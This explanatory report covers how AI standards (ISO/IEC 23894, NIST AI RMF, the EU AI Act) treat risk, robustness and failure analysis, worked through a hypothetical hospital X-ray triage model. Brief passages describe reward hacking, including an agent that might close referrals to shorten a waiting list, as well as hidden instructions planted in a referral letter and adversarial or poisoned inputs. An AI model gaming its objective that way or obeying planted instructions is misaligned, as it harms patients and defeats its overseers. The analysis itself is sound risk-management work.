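# Managing the risk of machine-learning failure: how robustness is rated, tested and documented under AI standards

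## Risk, failure modes, robustness and the types of standard

Risk management for machine learning means finding the ways a model can fail, judging how much each failure matters, testing for it, reducing it and keeping a record. Companies that build models do this work, and so do the hospitals, banks and public offices that use them. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC set out how they want it done in joint standards on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in a framework, and the European Union in a law, the AI Act. These documents share much of their vocabulary but do not always give the words the same meaning. None of them sets a numerical minimum for model performance.

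### An X-ray model and a new scanner

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to flag chest X-rays that look diseased, so that a radiologist sees those first. The model reads 20,000 scans a year, of which 400 show disease. In the developer's test before release, the model caught 95 of 100 diseased scans. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, was therefore 95%. If that holds in use, the model will miss 5% of the 400 diseased scans, or 20 a year.

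Then the hospital buys a new scanner, which takes a quarter of all scans, including 100 of the 400 diseased ones. The model catches only 80% of the diseased cases on the new scanner's images, so it misses 20. It also misses 15 of the 300 diseased cases scanned on the old machines. The total is 35 missed cases a year, where the hospital expected 20.

The model is the same file that passed the test. Sensitivity across the whole hospital falls to 365 in 400, or about 91%. That drop of less than four percentage points understates the problem for patients on the new scanner, for whom sensitivity falls by fifteen points.

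Accuracy, the share of all scans the model gets right, would be an even worse guide. A program that called every scan healthy would be right on 19,600 of the 20,000 scans, or 98%, but would miss all 400 patients.

### Failure modes, robustness and the words next to it

A failure mode is a specific way in which a model, or the system around it, fails to do what it should. A model that flags disease on medical scans might miss it on images from a new scanner, a network fault might leave a morning's scans unsorted, or a radiologist might come to trust the flags and skim the unflagged scans. The last two failures occur outside the model, but they can still harm patients. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), advises organisations to look at the whole system and its effect on the people around it.

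Under the AI Act, what a model "ought to do" depends on what its provider says it is for. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the conditions of use. So if the instructions for the X-ray model name three scanner types and the hospital buys a fourth, the 20 missed cases come from a use the provider never promised to support. That use still matters to the provider, because the Act also has a category for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and it is easy to foresee that a hospital will replace a scanner.

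Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those its makers built it on. Official definitions are often broader. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the first part of the 24029 series on testing neural networks, defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which nobody could test literally. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), a draft, starts from the same wording but makes it testable. The tester first writes down the domain, meaning the range of inputs the system is for, and then states whether the test concerns unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it. The draft's example is a speech recogniser for the German of Germany. A poor microphone or background chatter is an unusual condition inside the domain,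 whereas Austrian German lies outside it. Testing the system with Austrian speakers can still be useful, because users then know what happens if they try it.

The scanner problem is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Here the inputs themselves look different, but the draft also includes cases where only the mix of inputs changes. A speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women may perform differently overall where 80% of the speakers are men, even if no single voice is unusual. The same could happen at the hospital. If the company had included the new scanner in its test, but for only one in ten diseased scans, it would have measured a sensitivity of 93.5%. The hospital, where the new scanner produces one in four diseased scans, would still have got about 91%.

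An adversarial input is one that somebody alters on purpose to make a model err, for instance by changing an X-ray's pixels so slightly that a radiologist would see no difference. A new scanner can also degrade images, but an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. Good results on images from a new scanner are therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand an attack. The 2021 ISO/IEC report called errors caused by adversarial inputs "built-in malfunctions" of deep neural networks and described the known remedies as only partly effective.

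*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, defines three terms related to robustness. Accuracy is how close results come to the true values, and the 95 catches in 100 are a measure of it. Reliability is performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. A model that reads scans well but often crashes is accurate but unreliable. Security is protection against unauthorised access and use, and it fails when an intruder gets into the hospital's network and replaces the model with an altered copy. The new scanner exposes a lack of robustness, since there was no crash or intruder and the test result was correct for the scanners in the test.

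Documents differ on where one of these terms ends and the next begins, and adversarial inputs are the clearest case. The ISO/IEC draft counts resistance to them as part of robustness. The European Commission's text of the AI Act's *Article 15* lists them under cybersecurity and uses robustness for errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, adds "unexpected situations" to the robustness list, a phrase that probably fits a new scanner best. A company with separate teams for model quality and security needs to decide which one tests altered images, since each could read its own document and conclude that the job belongs to the other.

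"Sensitivity" also has two meanings. In medicine it is the share of true cases caught. In the ISO/IEC draft it is how much a model's outputs, or its confidence in them, change when the inputs vary. High sensitivity is desirable in the first sense and usually undesirable in the second, so anyone who writes a "sensitivity threshold" into a test plan has to state which sense applies.

### Two meanings of risk

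The word "risk" causes more confusion than any of these terms, because two traditions of risk management define it differently and AI standards draw on both.

ISO's older general standard for organisations, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), or ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, which can be positive, negative or both. A product launch is a risk in this sense partly because it might go better than planned.

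Product safety defines risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The AI Act uses this definition, which fits Smuha's description of the Act, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, as product safety legislation at heart, treating AI systems as products that someone has to make safe. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC use the same definition in prEN 18228, their draft standard for risk management under the Act (iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*). In that draft, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only where it can lead to one of those, and a hospital's lost income does not count.

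On the new scanner, the model misses 20 diseased scans instead of the 5 the hospital expected. This failure can be rated both ways.

Under ISO 31000, the managers start from the hospital's objectives, say shorter queues, a balanced budget and good care. The uncertainty is whether the model works on the new scanner. It turns out to miss 15 more cases a year, which may lead to complaints and legal claims, but the new scanner also gets patients through faster. Both effects belong in the same assessment. The 15 cases are fewer than one in every thousand scans, and a manager who weighs them against the shorter queue could rate the risk "moderate" without misreading the standard.

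Under the product-safety definition, the assessor starts from the patient. For someone with disease who is scanned on the new scanner, the chance of a miss has risen from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5. The assessor then needs the chance that a miss leads to injury. If a quarter of missed patients come to serious harm (a made-up figure), misses on the new scanner seriously harm five patients a year instead of one or two. The draft's definition also counts the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm, so having a radiologist read every unflagged scan the same day would lower that number. The shorter queue doesn't count in this calculation, though it may be considered later when somebody decides whether to accept the risk. With five people seriously harmed a year, the assessor would probably rate the risk "high".

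Under ISO 31000, a hospital may put patient safety above all its other objectives, and the two ratings will then be much the same. The product-safety definition does not leave that choice to the hospital. The definitions also treat possible benefits differently. If there had been a fair chance that the model would do better on the new scanner's sharper images, that chance would be part of the risk under ISO 31000, whereas in product safety it would only lower the risk.

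ISO/IEC 23894 belongs to the first tradition. It is meant to be used with ISO 31000 and copies that standard's clause structure. A note in ISO/IEC 23894 states that international standards define risk in significantly different ways and that the difference "can often cause confusion" for people trying to apply them. The European draft excludes the organisational meaning, stating that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". NIST's definition falls somewhere between the two. Its slides, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, define risk as a measure that combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences. This resembles the product-safety definition, except that the consequences may be positive or negative.

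In practice, a company that follows ISO/IEC 23894 and also sells in the EU needs two risk ratings, one that weighs benefits such as faster service against harms, and one that counts only harms such as injured patients. If its risk register puts both in a single "risk" column, readers will not be able to tell which kind of rating a "moderate" is.

Everyone defines residual risk in nearly the same way, as the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. A risk acceptance criterion is a limit, set in advance, that separates tolerable from intolerable risk.

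### What each document can oblige anyone to do

The documents also differ in how binding they are. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on process for any organisation that develops, produces, deploys or uses AI, and each organisation can adapt it to its own circumstances.

ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, sets requirements against which an accredited auditor can certify an organisation. It is a management system standard, so its requirements cover how an organisation runs its processes, not how a product performs. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares it with the NIST framework and the AI Act and finds that the three differ in legal status, in what they govern and in their idea of risk, so none can simply replace another. The Act, unlike the certificate, applies to particular AI systems and the parties who sell or use them. The company behind the X-ray model could hold a valid certificate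 even if its model catches only 80% of cases on the new scanner. An auditor would look for a working procedure for noticing and handling such a problem.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers test methods, and Part 1 is a technical report that surveys the field. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) covers formal methods, which aim to prove mathematically that a model keeps some property over a whole range of inputs. Part 3, the draft, covers statistical methods, the simplest of which measures the difference in performance between normal and changed conditions. The tester has to set a threshold before the test and justify it in the documentation. A model whose performance drops by less than the threshold counts as robust in that respect. The X-ray model's performance drops by 15 points, so it fails with a threshold of 10 but counts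 as robust with a threshold of 20, even though it misses the same 20 patients. The requirement to justify the threshold is the only safeguard against choosing a convenient one, and its effectiveness depends on who reads the justification.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) is voluntary, and NIST is currently revising it. Under the framework, people should use their judgement to choose both the measures of trustworthiness and the exact threshold values.

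The AI Act is binding law. It requires high-risk systems, the class to which most of its duties apply, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum level for it. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

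Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in some of the detail. These are European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. A product that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This makes conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider or an outside body shows that a system meets the law, much easier. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show conformity another way. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft prEN 18228 out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists it as not harmonised. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level, and a final version along the same lines wouldn't either.

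| Document | Addressee | Force | Performance figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI | Guidance | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that provide, produce or use AI | Voluntary; auditors can certify against it | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | People who test neural networks | Voluntary test methods; Part 3 is a draft | None; the tester sets the threshold |
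| NIST AI RMF | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Voluntary framework | None; a matter of judgement |
| EU AI Act | Providers, deployers and others in the supply chain | Binding law | None; "appropriate level" |
| prEN 18228 | Providers of AI systems | Draft; no legal effect yet | None; the provider sets the criteria |

It is reasonable for the last column to be empty, because these documents cover X-ray models, speech recognisers and credit scoring alike, and no single figure would suit them all. A 5% miss rate might be excellent for one disease and unacceptable for another. But this means an organisation can follow every voluntary document in the table with a poor model, as long as it sets generous limits and writes down its reasons. A regulator could still argue that 80% on the new scanner is not an "appropriate level" under the Act, but would have to get a minimum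 figure from another source.

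## Finding the ways a model can fail

These documents don't set the figures, so an organisation has to set its own limits, and it can only do so for failures it has thought of. If the X-ray model's developer had never considered a change of scanner, the model would still have caught 95 in 100 cases in testing, and nobody would have noticed that there was no figure for new scanners. The work therefore starts with a list of failure modes. Teams usually begin with published lists of what goes wrong in AI systems. They then search their own system part by part, because published lists don't cover details such as which scanner a hospital plans to buy.

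### The identification step in ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894 is not much use on its own. It takes its definitions from ISO 31000 and two other standards, and its only comment on the first three of ISO 31000's principles is "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". Deussen (2022), the standard's editor, explains in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* that the standard adopts all of ISO 31000 and adds considerations specific to AI.

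The process has a set order, although teams often go back a step. The organisation first settles the scope (which system, where and for how long), the context (the law, its contracts, the people affected) and the criteria for judging risks. It then identifies risks, analyses how likely and how serious each one is, and evaluates the results against the criteria before deciding what to do about the risks. It communicates, monitors and keeps records throughout.

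Identification takes up about three pages of the standard, more than any other step. Deussen lists five parts. For the new scanner they would go roughly like this:

1. The team lists the assets, meaning anything of value that a failure could damage. This covers what is valuable to the organisation, to individuals and to society, so patients' health belongs here as well as the hospital's reputation.
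2. It looks for risk sources, the things that could give rise to trouble. Buying a scanner is one.
3. It works out possible events and outcomes. The model might score a diseased scan from the new machine too low and leave it unflagged.
4. It records the controls that already exist. At this hospital a radiologist eventually reads every scan, flagged or not.
5. It writes down the consequences. A patient gets a diagnosis late, and the hospital may face a claim.

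The team records the existing controls in the fourth entry and the consequences in the fifth, so it judges the consequences with those controls in place. This is sensible only if the controls work. If the radiologists have started to skim unflagged scans, the fourth entry is wrong and the fifth will understate the consequences.

*AI Cards* (2024), a proposal for machine-readable risk documents, cites a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found ISO/IEC 23894 insufficient for the AI Act. It adds that the standard defines risk without reference to possible harm to individuals. This is a fair criticism of the definition but slightly unfair as a criticism of the identification step, which has a separate entry for value to individuals. A hospital that fills in that entry properly will include its patients, but the standard doesn't require this, so a hospital could leave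 the entry nearly blank.

The ISO/IEC standard also recommends dialogue with varied groups inside and outside the organisation, partly because they can help to spot risks in how the organisation collects data, or in using the data for people who are unlike the rest. In a hospital, these groups should include the radiographers who operate the machines, since they probably knew about the new scanner months before the model's developer did.

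### Objectives, risk sources and the life cycle

Two annexes help in drawing up the list. Annex A contains eleven objectives an organisation may want to protect. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the US standards institute, gives them all: robustness, safety, security, privacy, fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, ease of maintenance, the effect on the environment, expertise in AI, and a supply of good data for training and testing. Annex B contains seven risk sources: complexity of the environment, lack of transparency and explainability, level of automation, machine learning itself, system hardware, the system life cycle, and technology readiness.

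A simple way to use the annexes is to ask whether each source threatens each objective. That makes 77 pairs, and a team can dismiss many of them in seconds. Robustness (A.9) deserves more time. The environment threatens it because hospitals' machines and patients keep changing. The life cycle threatens it if nobody has the job of retesting the model after a purchase. Hardware can also threaten it, through a faulty detector or a memory error.

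The machine-learning source is the most direct threat, because the model is trained to recognize diseased lungs only from its training data. Those data may contain too few images from the new scanner, or none. Some labels may be wrong, and someone may have tampered with the files. These problems weaken the model before it reaches the hospital, though the effect may show only when conditions change.

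"Lack of robustness" is still too vague to list as a failure. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the AI Act, argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. One has to state the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what", and the answers depend on the use case, the data and the model. For example, "lack of robustness" could be restated as "sensitivity falls when images come from a scanner that was not in the training data", which can be tested.

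The same headings recur in ISO/IEC 42001. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) has robustness at C.2.8 and risk sources related to machine learning at C.3.4, so one list can serve both standards. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition, marks Annex C as "informative", meaning it contains no requirements. The annexes of ISO/IEC 23894 have the same status. A team can skip these annexes and still follow either standard, but it would lose a ready-made checklist.

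Annex C of ISO/IEC 23894 gives an example of how the risk process maps onto the life cycle of an AI system, from the first idea to retirement. The mapping is useful because a failure may start at one stage and appear at another. For example, if scans are labelled wrongly during development and the test scans have the same errors, the pre-release test won't reveal the problem, and the model will miss patients in operation. A team that looks for failures only at its current stage will tend to find them late.

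For developers of medical products, ISO (2025) has drafted a more specific guide to applying ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, to devices that use machine learning. According to the draft, ISO/IEC 23894 does not specifically address medical devices. Fourteen of the draft's roughly 30 pages are annexes with examples of hazards and guidance on identifying them. The draft is probably the better starting point for the X-ray model, with the ISO/IEC annexes as a check for what a device manufacturer might overlook, such as environmental impact or a lack of AI expertise.

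### What the research lists divide differently

Researchers were drawing up similar lists before ISO/IEC 23894 came out in February 2023, and three lists from 2022 show where the approach comes from. They include many of the same items but group them differently, which affects what a team notices.

Zhang, Chan, Yan and Bose give the simplest division in their overview of risk-aware AI systems. They separate data-level risks, such as bias, dataset shift and adversarial attacks, from model-level risks, such as a badly specified model or uncertain predictions. This division suits a data science team, but it has no obvious place for the risk that a radiologist trusts a model's flags too much.

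In *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, Steimers and Schneider (2022), who come from occupational safety, divide the sources of risk into two groups. The first covers ethical aspects: fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The second covers factors that affect reliability and robustness: the complexity of the task and its surroundings, transparency, security, hardware and technological maturity. Under automation, they warn that human supervision does not automatically make a system safer, because the supervisor's reaction time and understanding of the situation bring risks of their own.

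Steimers and Schneider compared their list with work in progress at the ISO/IEC committee that wrote the standard, which is why five of their eight headings match sources in Annex B almost word for word. The other three (fairness, privacy and security) are risk sources in their paper but objectives in Annex A, meaning things the organisation stands to lose. Either approach works, but a register that mixes them will list the same failure twice, for example as "poor security" under causes and as "security" under objectives.

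They also checked their list against fatal accidents, asking whether a risk assessment based on it would have had to address the technical faults that investigators later found. Hardware was missing from the list, so they added it. Few lists are tested even this much, but the check is modest. Past fatal accidents can reveal only the kinds of gaps that have already led to deaths, and the check does not show that teams with the list find more failures than teams without it.

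*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) separates first-order risks from the second-order risks they cause. First-order risks arise from choices in conceiving, designing and building the system. They include risks from the training data, the algorithm, robustness, the intended application and "misapplication", the use of a sound system for the wrong purpose. Second-order risks, such as those to safety or privacy, arise when first-order failures have effects in the real world. A team may therefore drop a second-order risk if its system lacks the first-order weakness behind it. This saves work, but it depends on how well the team knows its own system. A developer that wrongly believed its model could handle any scanner would also drop the risk of harm to patients.

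Tan and colleagues also show why older risk lists for ordinary software are a poor substitute. In one taxonomy, only one of twelve risks concerns the effect on users, society or the environment, and in another, only two of 64 concern users. Almost all the rest are threats to the project or the organisation behind it.

The new scanner falls under a different heading in each list. In Zhang and colleagues' list, it is dataset shift, a data problem. Steimers and Schneider put it under the complexity of the environment, and give a very similar example in which someone replaces a sensor with a variant that has a different bias voltage, and the model's inputs drift. In Tan and colleagues' scheme, it could be a training data risk, like their self-driving car that learned on Swedish roads and has never seen a kangaroo, or a robustness risk, because the inputs fall outside what the model learned from.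 Deliberately altered images are classified even less consistently, as a data risk in the first list, a security risk in the second and a robustness risk in the third.

None of these schemes is wrong, but a company that gives each heading to a different department should choose one scheme for assigning the work and use the others only to look for gaps.

### Lists for language models and agents

The 2022 lists were mostly written for models with one task, but users of a language model will apply it to tasks that nobody had in mind. As a result, it has become much more common for a team to face a problem described in Tan and colleagues' paper, where building on somebody else's pretrained model means giving up control over the training data and often being unable to inspect them. If the hospital's supplier used such a model to draft radiology reports, the supplier could record "errors in the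 training data" as a risk source but might have no way to look for those errors.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) is a catalogue for general-purpose AI. It describes risk sources and measures for managing them, but doesn't advise when to use each measure. It also notes that some measures are themselves sources of risk, which most lists leave out. For instance, a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing overdoses might also keep the safe dose from a nurse who urgently needs it.

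*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) connects tests of language models and agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering) to the activities in ISO/IEC 23894. It covers safety, robustness, fairness, transparency, oversight and efficiency, and the depth of evaluation depends on how capable a system is and how risky its deployment is. Annex A of the standard also includes the first four, but not oversight, which is arguably what matters most for an agent. The framework is more useful for measuring known problems than for discovering new ones, since a team still has to work out what could go wrong with its own agent.

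Steimers and Schneider had already described reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well that its designers did not intend. In their example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people keeps its sensors on them wherever they go and may miss critical events elsewhere. Similarly, an agent instructed to shorten a hospital's waiting list might close referrals.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

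Published lists remind a team of possible failures, but they do not give it a method for examining its own system. For such methods, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) refers readers to IEC 31010, an international catalogue of risk assessment techniques. One of the best known is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which grew out of US military engineering in the 1940s. The team divides the system into components and fills in a table row for each way a component can fail.

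The X-ray system's components include the scanner, the network, the software that prepares each image, the model, the sorted worklist and the radiologist. A row for the preparation software could come about as follows.

1. Component: the team writes down what the part is for. This software adjusts every image to the range of brightness that the model learned from.
2. Failure: it asks how the part could fail to do that. The software might apply the old scanners' settings to the new scanner's images.
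3. Effect: it follows the failure outwards. The images reach the model too dark, the scores drop, diseased scans go unflagged and patients wait.
4. Cause: it asks why this would happen. The hospital installed a scanner and nobody updated the settings.
5. Detection: it asks what would reveal the problem today. Here the answer is nothing, because a dark image is still a valid file and the software reports no error. A monthly count of flags per scanner would probably show it.

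Teams normally then score each row for severity, occurrence and detection. The fifth column is useful even without scores, because an empty cell there means the hospital would first learn of the failure from a patient.

The row for the model itself is harder to write. A pump that delivers no water has failed, but the X-ray model misses 5 diseased scans in 100 even when it is working normally. "Misses a diseased scan" is therefore too broad a failure mode to identify a cause. The team has to divide it by condition, such as misses on the new scanner, in children or in patients with pacemakers. There could always be more conditions, and FMEA has no step for finding them. Tan and colleagues mention an automated essay grader for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, which favoured long words and long essays over relevant content. Somebody might have thought of that beforehand, but filling in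 a row for "grader" would not have led them to it.

FMEA also considers failures one at a time, but some do most of their damage in combination. Among 100 diseased patients a year, the new scanner raises the model's misses from 5 to 20. Suppose a radiologist who reads the unflagged scans carefully catches nine in ten of the model's misses, while one who skims catches half (both figures are invented). The new scanner alone then leaves 2 patients undiagnosed and skimming alone leaves about 2.5, but the two together leave 10. An FMEA table with a separate row for each failure would hide this, because each looks tolerable by itself. Deussen includes combinations and sequences of risks in what an organisation's criteria should cover, and a team using FMEA has to add them by hand.

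Its largest omission is harm from a system in which everything works as intended, because each row has to start with a component that fails.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm instead. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it out in a 2018 handbook. They treat safety as a problem of control. People and machines give instructions to one another, and an instruction that is unsafe in the circumstances can cause an accident even if no part breaks.

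The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the hospital, a loss would be a patient harmed by a late diagnosis, and the hazard would be a scan showing disease that waits too long to be read. Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The model sets the order of the radiologists' work. The managers decide which scanners to buy and whether the model stays in service, and the developer issues updates and instructions. Drawing the diagram is often enough to expose a gap. Here, no arrow runs from the radiologists back to the developer, because nobody tells the developer about missed cases.

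The team then takes each instruction, or "control action", and asks in which circumstances it would be unsafe. The method prescribes four questions. For the action "flag this scan", they give:

- The model does not flag a scan that shows disease.
- It flags a healthy scan, which goes ahead of a diseased one.
- It flags a diseased scan too late, after the radiologist has finished for the day.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long. This makes little sense for a single flag, but it fits the managers' decision to keep the model running, which goes on too long if they leave it in service for months after a change of scanner.

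Finally, the team looks for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. Managers might keep the model running because they believe the pre-release test covered every scanner, or because they receive one sensitivity figure for the whole hospital, and 91% doesn't look alarming. A team using FMEA would be unlikely to find these explanations, because neither the managers nor the monthly report is a component that breaks.

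The second question also reveals harm from a model that works as specified. Suppose the developer promised 95% sensitivity and one false alarm in every ten healthy scans (the second figure is again invented), and the model achieves both. With the old scanners, it would flag 380 diseased scans and 1,960 healthy ones a year, so about five flags in six would be false. The 20 diseased patients without a flag now wait behind the flagged scans, whereas before the hospital had the model, a radiologist would have read their scans in order of arrival. If the department clears its queue every day, they wait an hour or so longer. If it has a two-week backlog, they are worse off than with no model, because every new flagged scan goes ahead of theirs.

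STPA also has gaps. It produces no rates, so the hospital cannot use it to estimate whether an unsafe action will happen once a year or once a day. It depends heavily on the diagram, and a team that leaves out the night shift will find none of that shift's problems. Because the diagram usually shows the model as a single box, the analysis may stop at "the model does not flag a diseased scan" without reaching the labels or image settings that would explain the failure. FMEA is better at finding these causes, which is a good reason to use both methods if there is time. If there is time for only one, STPA is probably better when the main worry is how people use the model, and FMEA when it is the technical chain from scanner to score.

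The case for STPA is stronger for agents, because their whole purpose is to take actions. Suppose the hospital lets a language model read radiologists' reports and book follow-up scans. Using the four questions, an analyst would quickly see that the agent could fail to book an urgent scan, book one for the wrong patient, book before a doctor has confirmed the finding, or keep rebooking after the patient has cancelled. Looking for causes might then lead the analyst to a referral letter in which somebody has hidden instructions to the agent. A table of components would have grouped all these problems in one or two rows labelled "language model".

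### A first list for the X-ray model

Put together, the published lists and the two searches might give the hospital and the developer a list like this one.

| Failure mode | Where it starts | Effect | Search most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses more disease on the new scanner's images | Operation | 20 misses in 100 diseased scans, where the hospital expected 5 | FMEA |
| Training labels call some diseased scans healthy | Development | The model learns to pass over the same disease | FMEA, if the team counts the data as a component |
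| Flags arrive late or not at all after a network fault | Operation | A morning's scans stay unsorted | FMEA |
| Staff trust the flags and skim unflagged scans | Operation | Nobody corrects the model's misses | STPA |
| False alarms push unflagged patients back | Design | Some patients wait longer than they would without the model | STPA |
| Somebody alters images or replaces the model on purpose | Development or operation | The model errs where the attacker wants it to | Threat modelling |

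The mislabelled data are easy to underrate because the pre-release test may hide them. Suppose the same people labelled the training scans and the test set, and overlooked a faint type of tumour in both. The model caught 95 of the 100 test scans they labelled diseased. If they had labelled five other diseased scans in the test set healthy, and the model missed those too, its real sensitivity was 95 in 105, or about 90%. The test would have counted those five misses as correct answers. To find this failure, somebody has to check the labels against another source, such as later biopsies.

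Deliberate manipulation needs a separate search because FMEA and STPA can both accommodate an attacker, but neither starts from one. A team that thinks in terms of faults will tend to treat an attack as a rare accident. Steimers and Schneider describe two main ways to manipulate a model: changing the inputs it receives in use, or inserting bad examples into its training data. They also cite an attack using physical objects, in which researchers put stickers on traffic signs to make a model misread them. In threat modelling, a team first asks who might want the model to fail and what access they have. At the hospital, that might be a former employee who still has a password. HITRUST's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a comparison by a company that certifies information security, links threat modelling to the step in which an organisation identifies its controls.

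The list also has to allow for new entries. ISO/IEC 23894 warns that AI systems, customers' expectations and the law all change, and a new entry can become necessary even when the scanners and the model stay the same. Steimers and Schneider call one such case concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. For example, if new medical guidance advised radiologists to follow up small nodules that they used to ignore, a model that had been correct to leave those nodules unflagged would now be missing them.

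## Rating each failure and setting a limit before testing

The hospital's first list has six failures, and it will grow. Nobody can test for all of them at once, so the team rates each one to decide where to start. It also needs a limit for each failure, beyond which somebody has to change the model or stop using it. Many organisations take both the ratings and the limits from the same spreadsheet, but a method that ranks failures well may not help decide which ones are tolerable.

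### Expected harm

The most direct rating multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity:

expected harm = probability × severity

If a quarter of missed patients come to serious harm, as assumed earlier for illustration, a diseased patient on the new scanner has a 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 chance of serious harm. Among 100 such patients a year, that is five serious harms, compared with 1.25 at the sensitivity the developer measured before release.

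The result is in units people understand, and the hospital can weigh it against other things, such as the cost of having a second radiologist read every scan from the new machine. But an average doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A failure that is certain to injure one patient a year gets the same score as one with a 1% chance each year of injuring a hundred patients at once, and many hospitals would worry more about the mass injury.

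Adding up different kinds of harm is harder. A false alarm causes anxiety and an unnecessary follow-up, so a full calculation needs to state how many false alarms are as bad as one missed tumour. Some harms hardly fit the formula. The draft European standard prEN 18228 counts any interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person suffers no detriment, such as when a stranger looks at someone's scans without consent. According to a note in the draft, which iTeh Standards previews, the draft's definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure.

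### Risk matrices

A risk matrix avoids exact numbers. The team picks a band for how often a failure happens and another for how bad it is, then reads the rating off a grid. The hospital might use this one:

| Events a year | Minor (delay, no lasting harm) | Serious (lasting harm) | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | Medium | High | High |
| 1 to 10 | Low | Medium | High |
| Fewer than 1 | Low | Low | Medium |

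The scanner failure could go in more than one cell of the matrix, depending on what is counted. An assessor who treats every miss as serious, because any miss could cause serious harm, counts 20 a year and rates the failure high. A colleague who counts only the patients who are seriously harmed finds five a year and rates it medium. The colleague would also have rated it medium before the new scanner arrived, when the count was 1.25 a year, so the matrix shows no change even though the harm has quadrupled.

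*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyses risk matrices mathematically and finds that both problems are general. Nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, so two users may give the same risk opposite ratings. Typical matrices can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and they can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%).

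Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a network fault delays nine patients a year by a week each, and a software fault delays twelve by a day each. The network fault causes 63 patient-days of delay a year, and the software fault causes 12. The hospital's matrix still rates the network fault low and the software fault medium, because only the software fault delays more than ten patients.

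Such errors do the most damage when frequent failures tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox showed that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", meaning that ranking the risks at random would be better. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, points out that this pattern is quite common. Hospitals probably see it often, since small delays happen daily and disastrous misdiagnoses are much rarer.

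### The risk priority number and its replacement

Teams that use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) have traditionally scored each row of their table with a risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Each score runs from 1 to 10, so the RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect.

For the scanner failure, the team might rate severity 9, because a late diagnosis can shorten a life, and occurrence 8, because the model misses one diseased scan in five. Detection gets a 10, because nothing at the hospital would reveal the problem. The RPN is 9 × 8 × 10, or 720. But another team might count misses as a share of all scans. The new scanner takes 5,000 scans a year, so the same 20 misses are one in 250, and an occurrence score of 5 would look reasonable. The RPN would then be 9 × 5 × 10, or 450.

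Suppose the hospital starts counting flags per scanner each month, and the detection score falls from 10 to 4. The first team's RPN drops from 720 to 288, but the model still misses just as many patients until somebody acts on the count.

The formula's best-known fault is that it gives all three scores equal weight. A failure with scores of 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection has an RPN of 100, and so does one with scores of 2, 10 and 5. The first is rare but may kill someone, while the second is frequent but has little effect. Multiplying the scores is also questionable because they are ranks. A failure with a severity score of 10 isn't necessarily exactly five times as bad as one with a score of 2.

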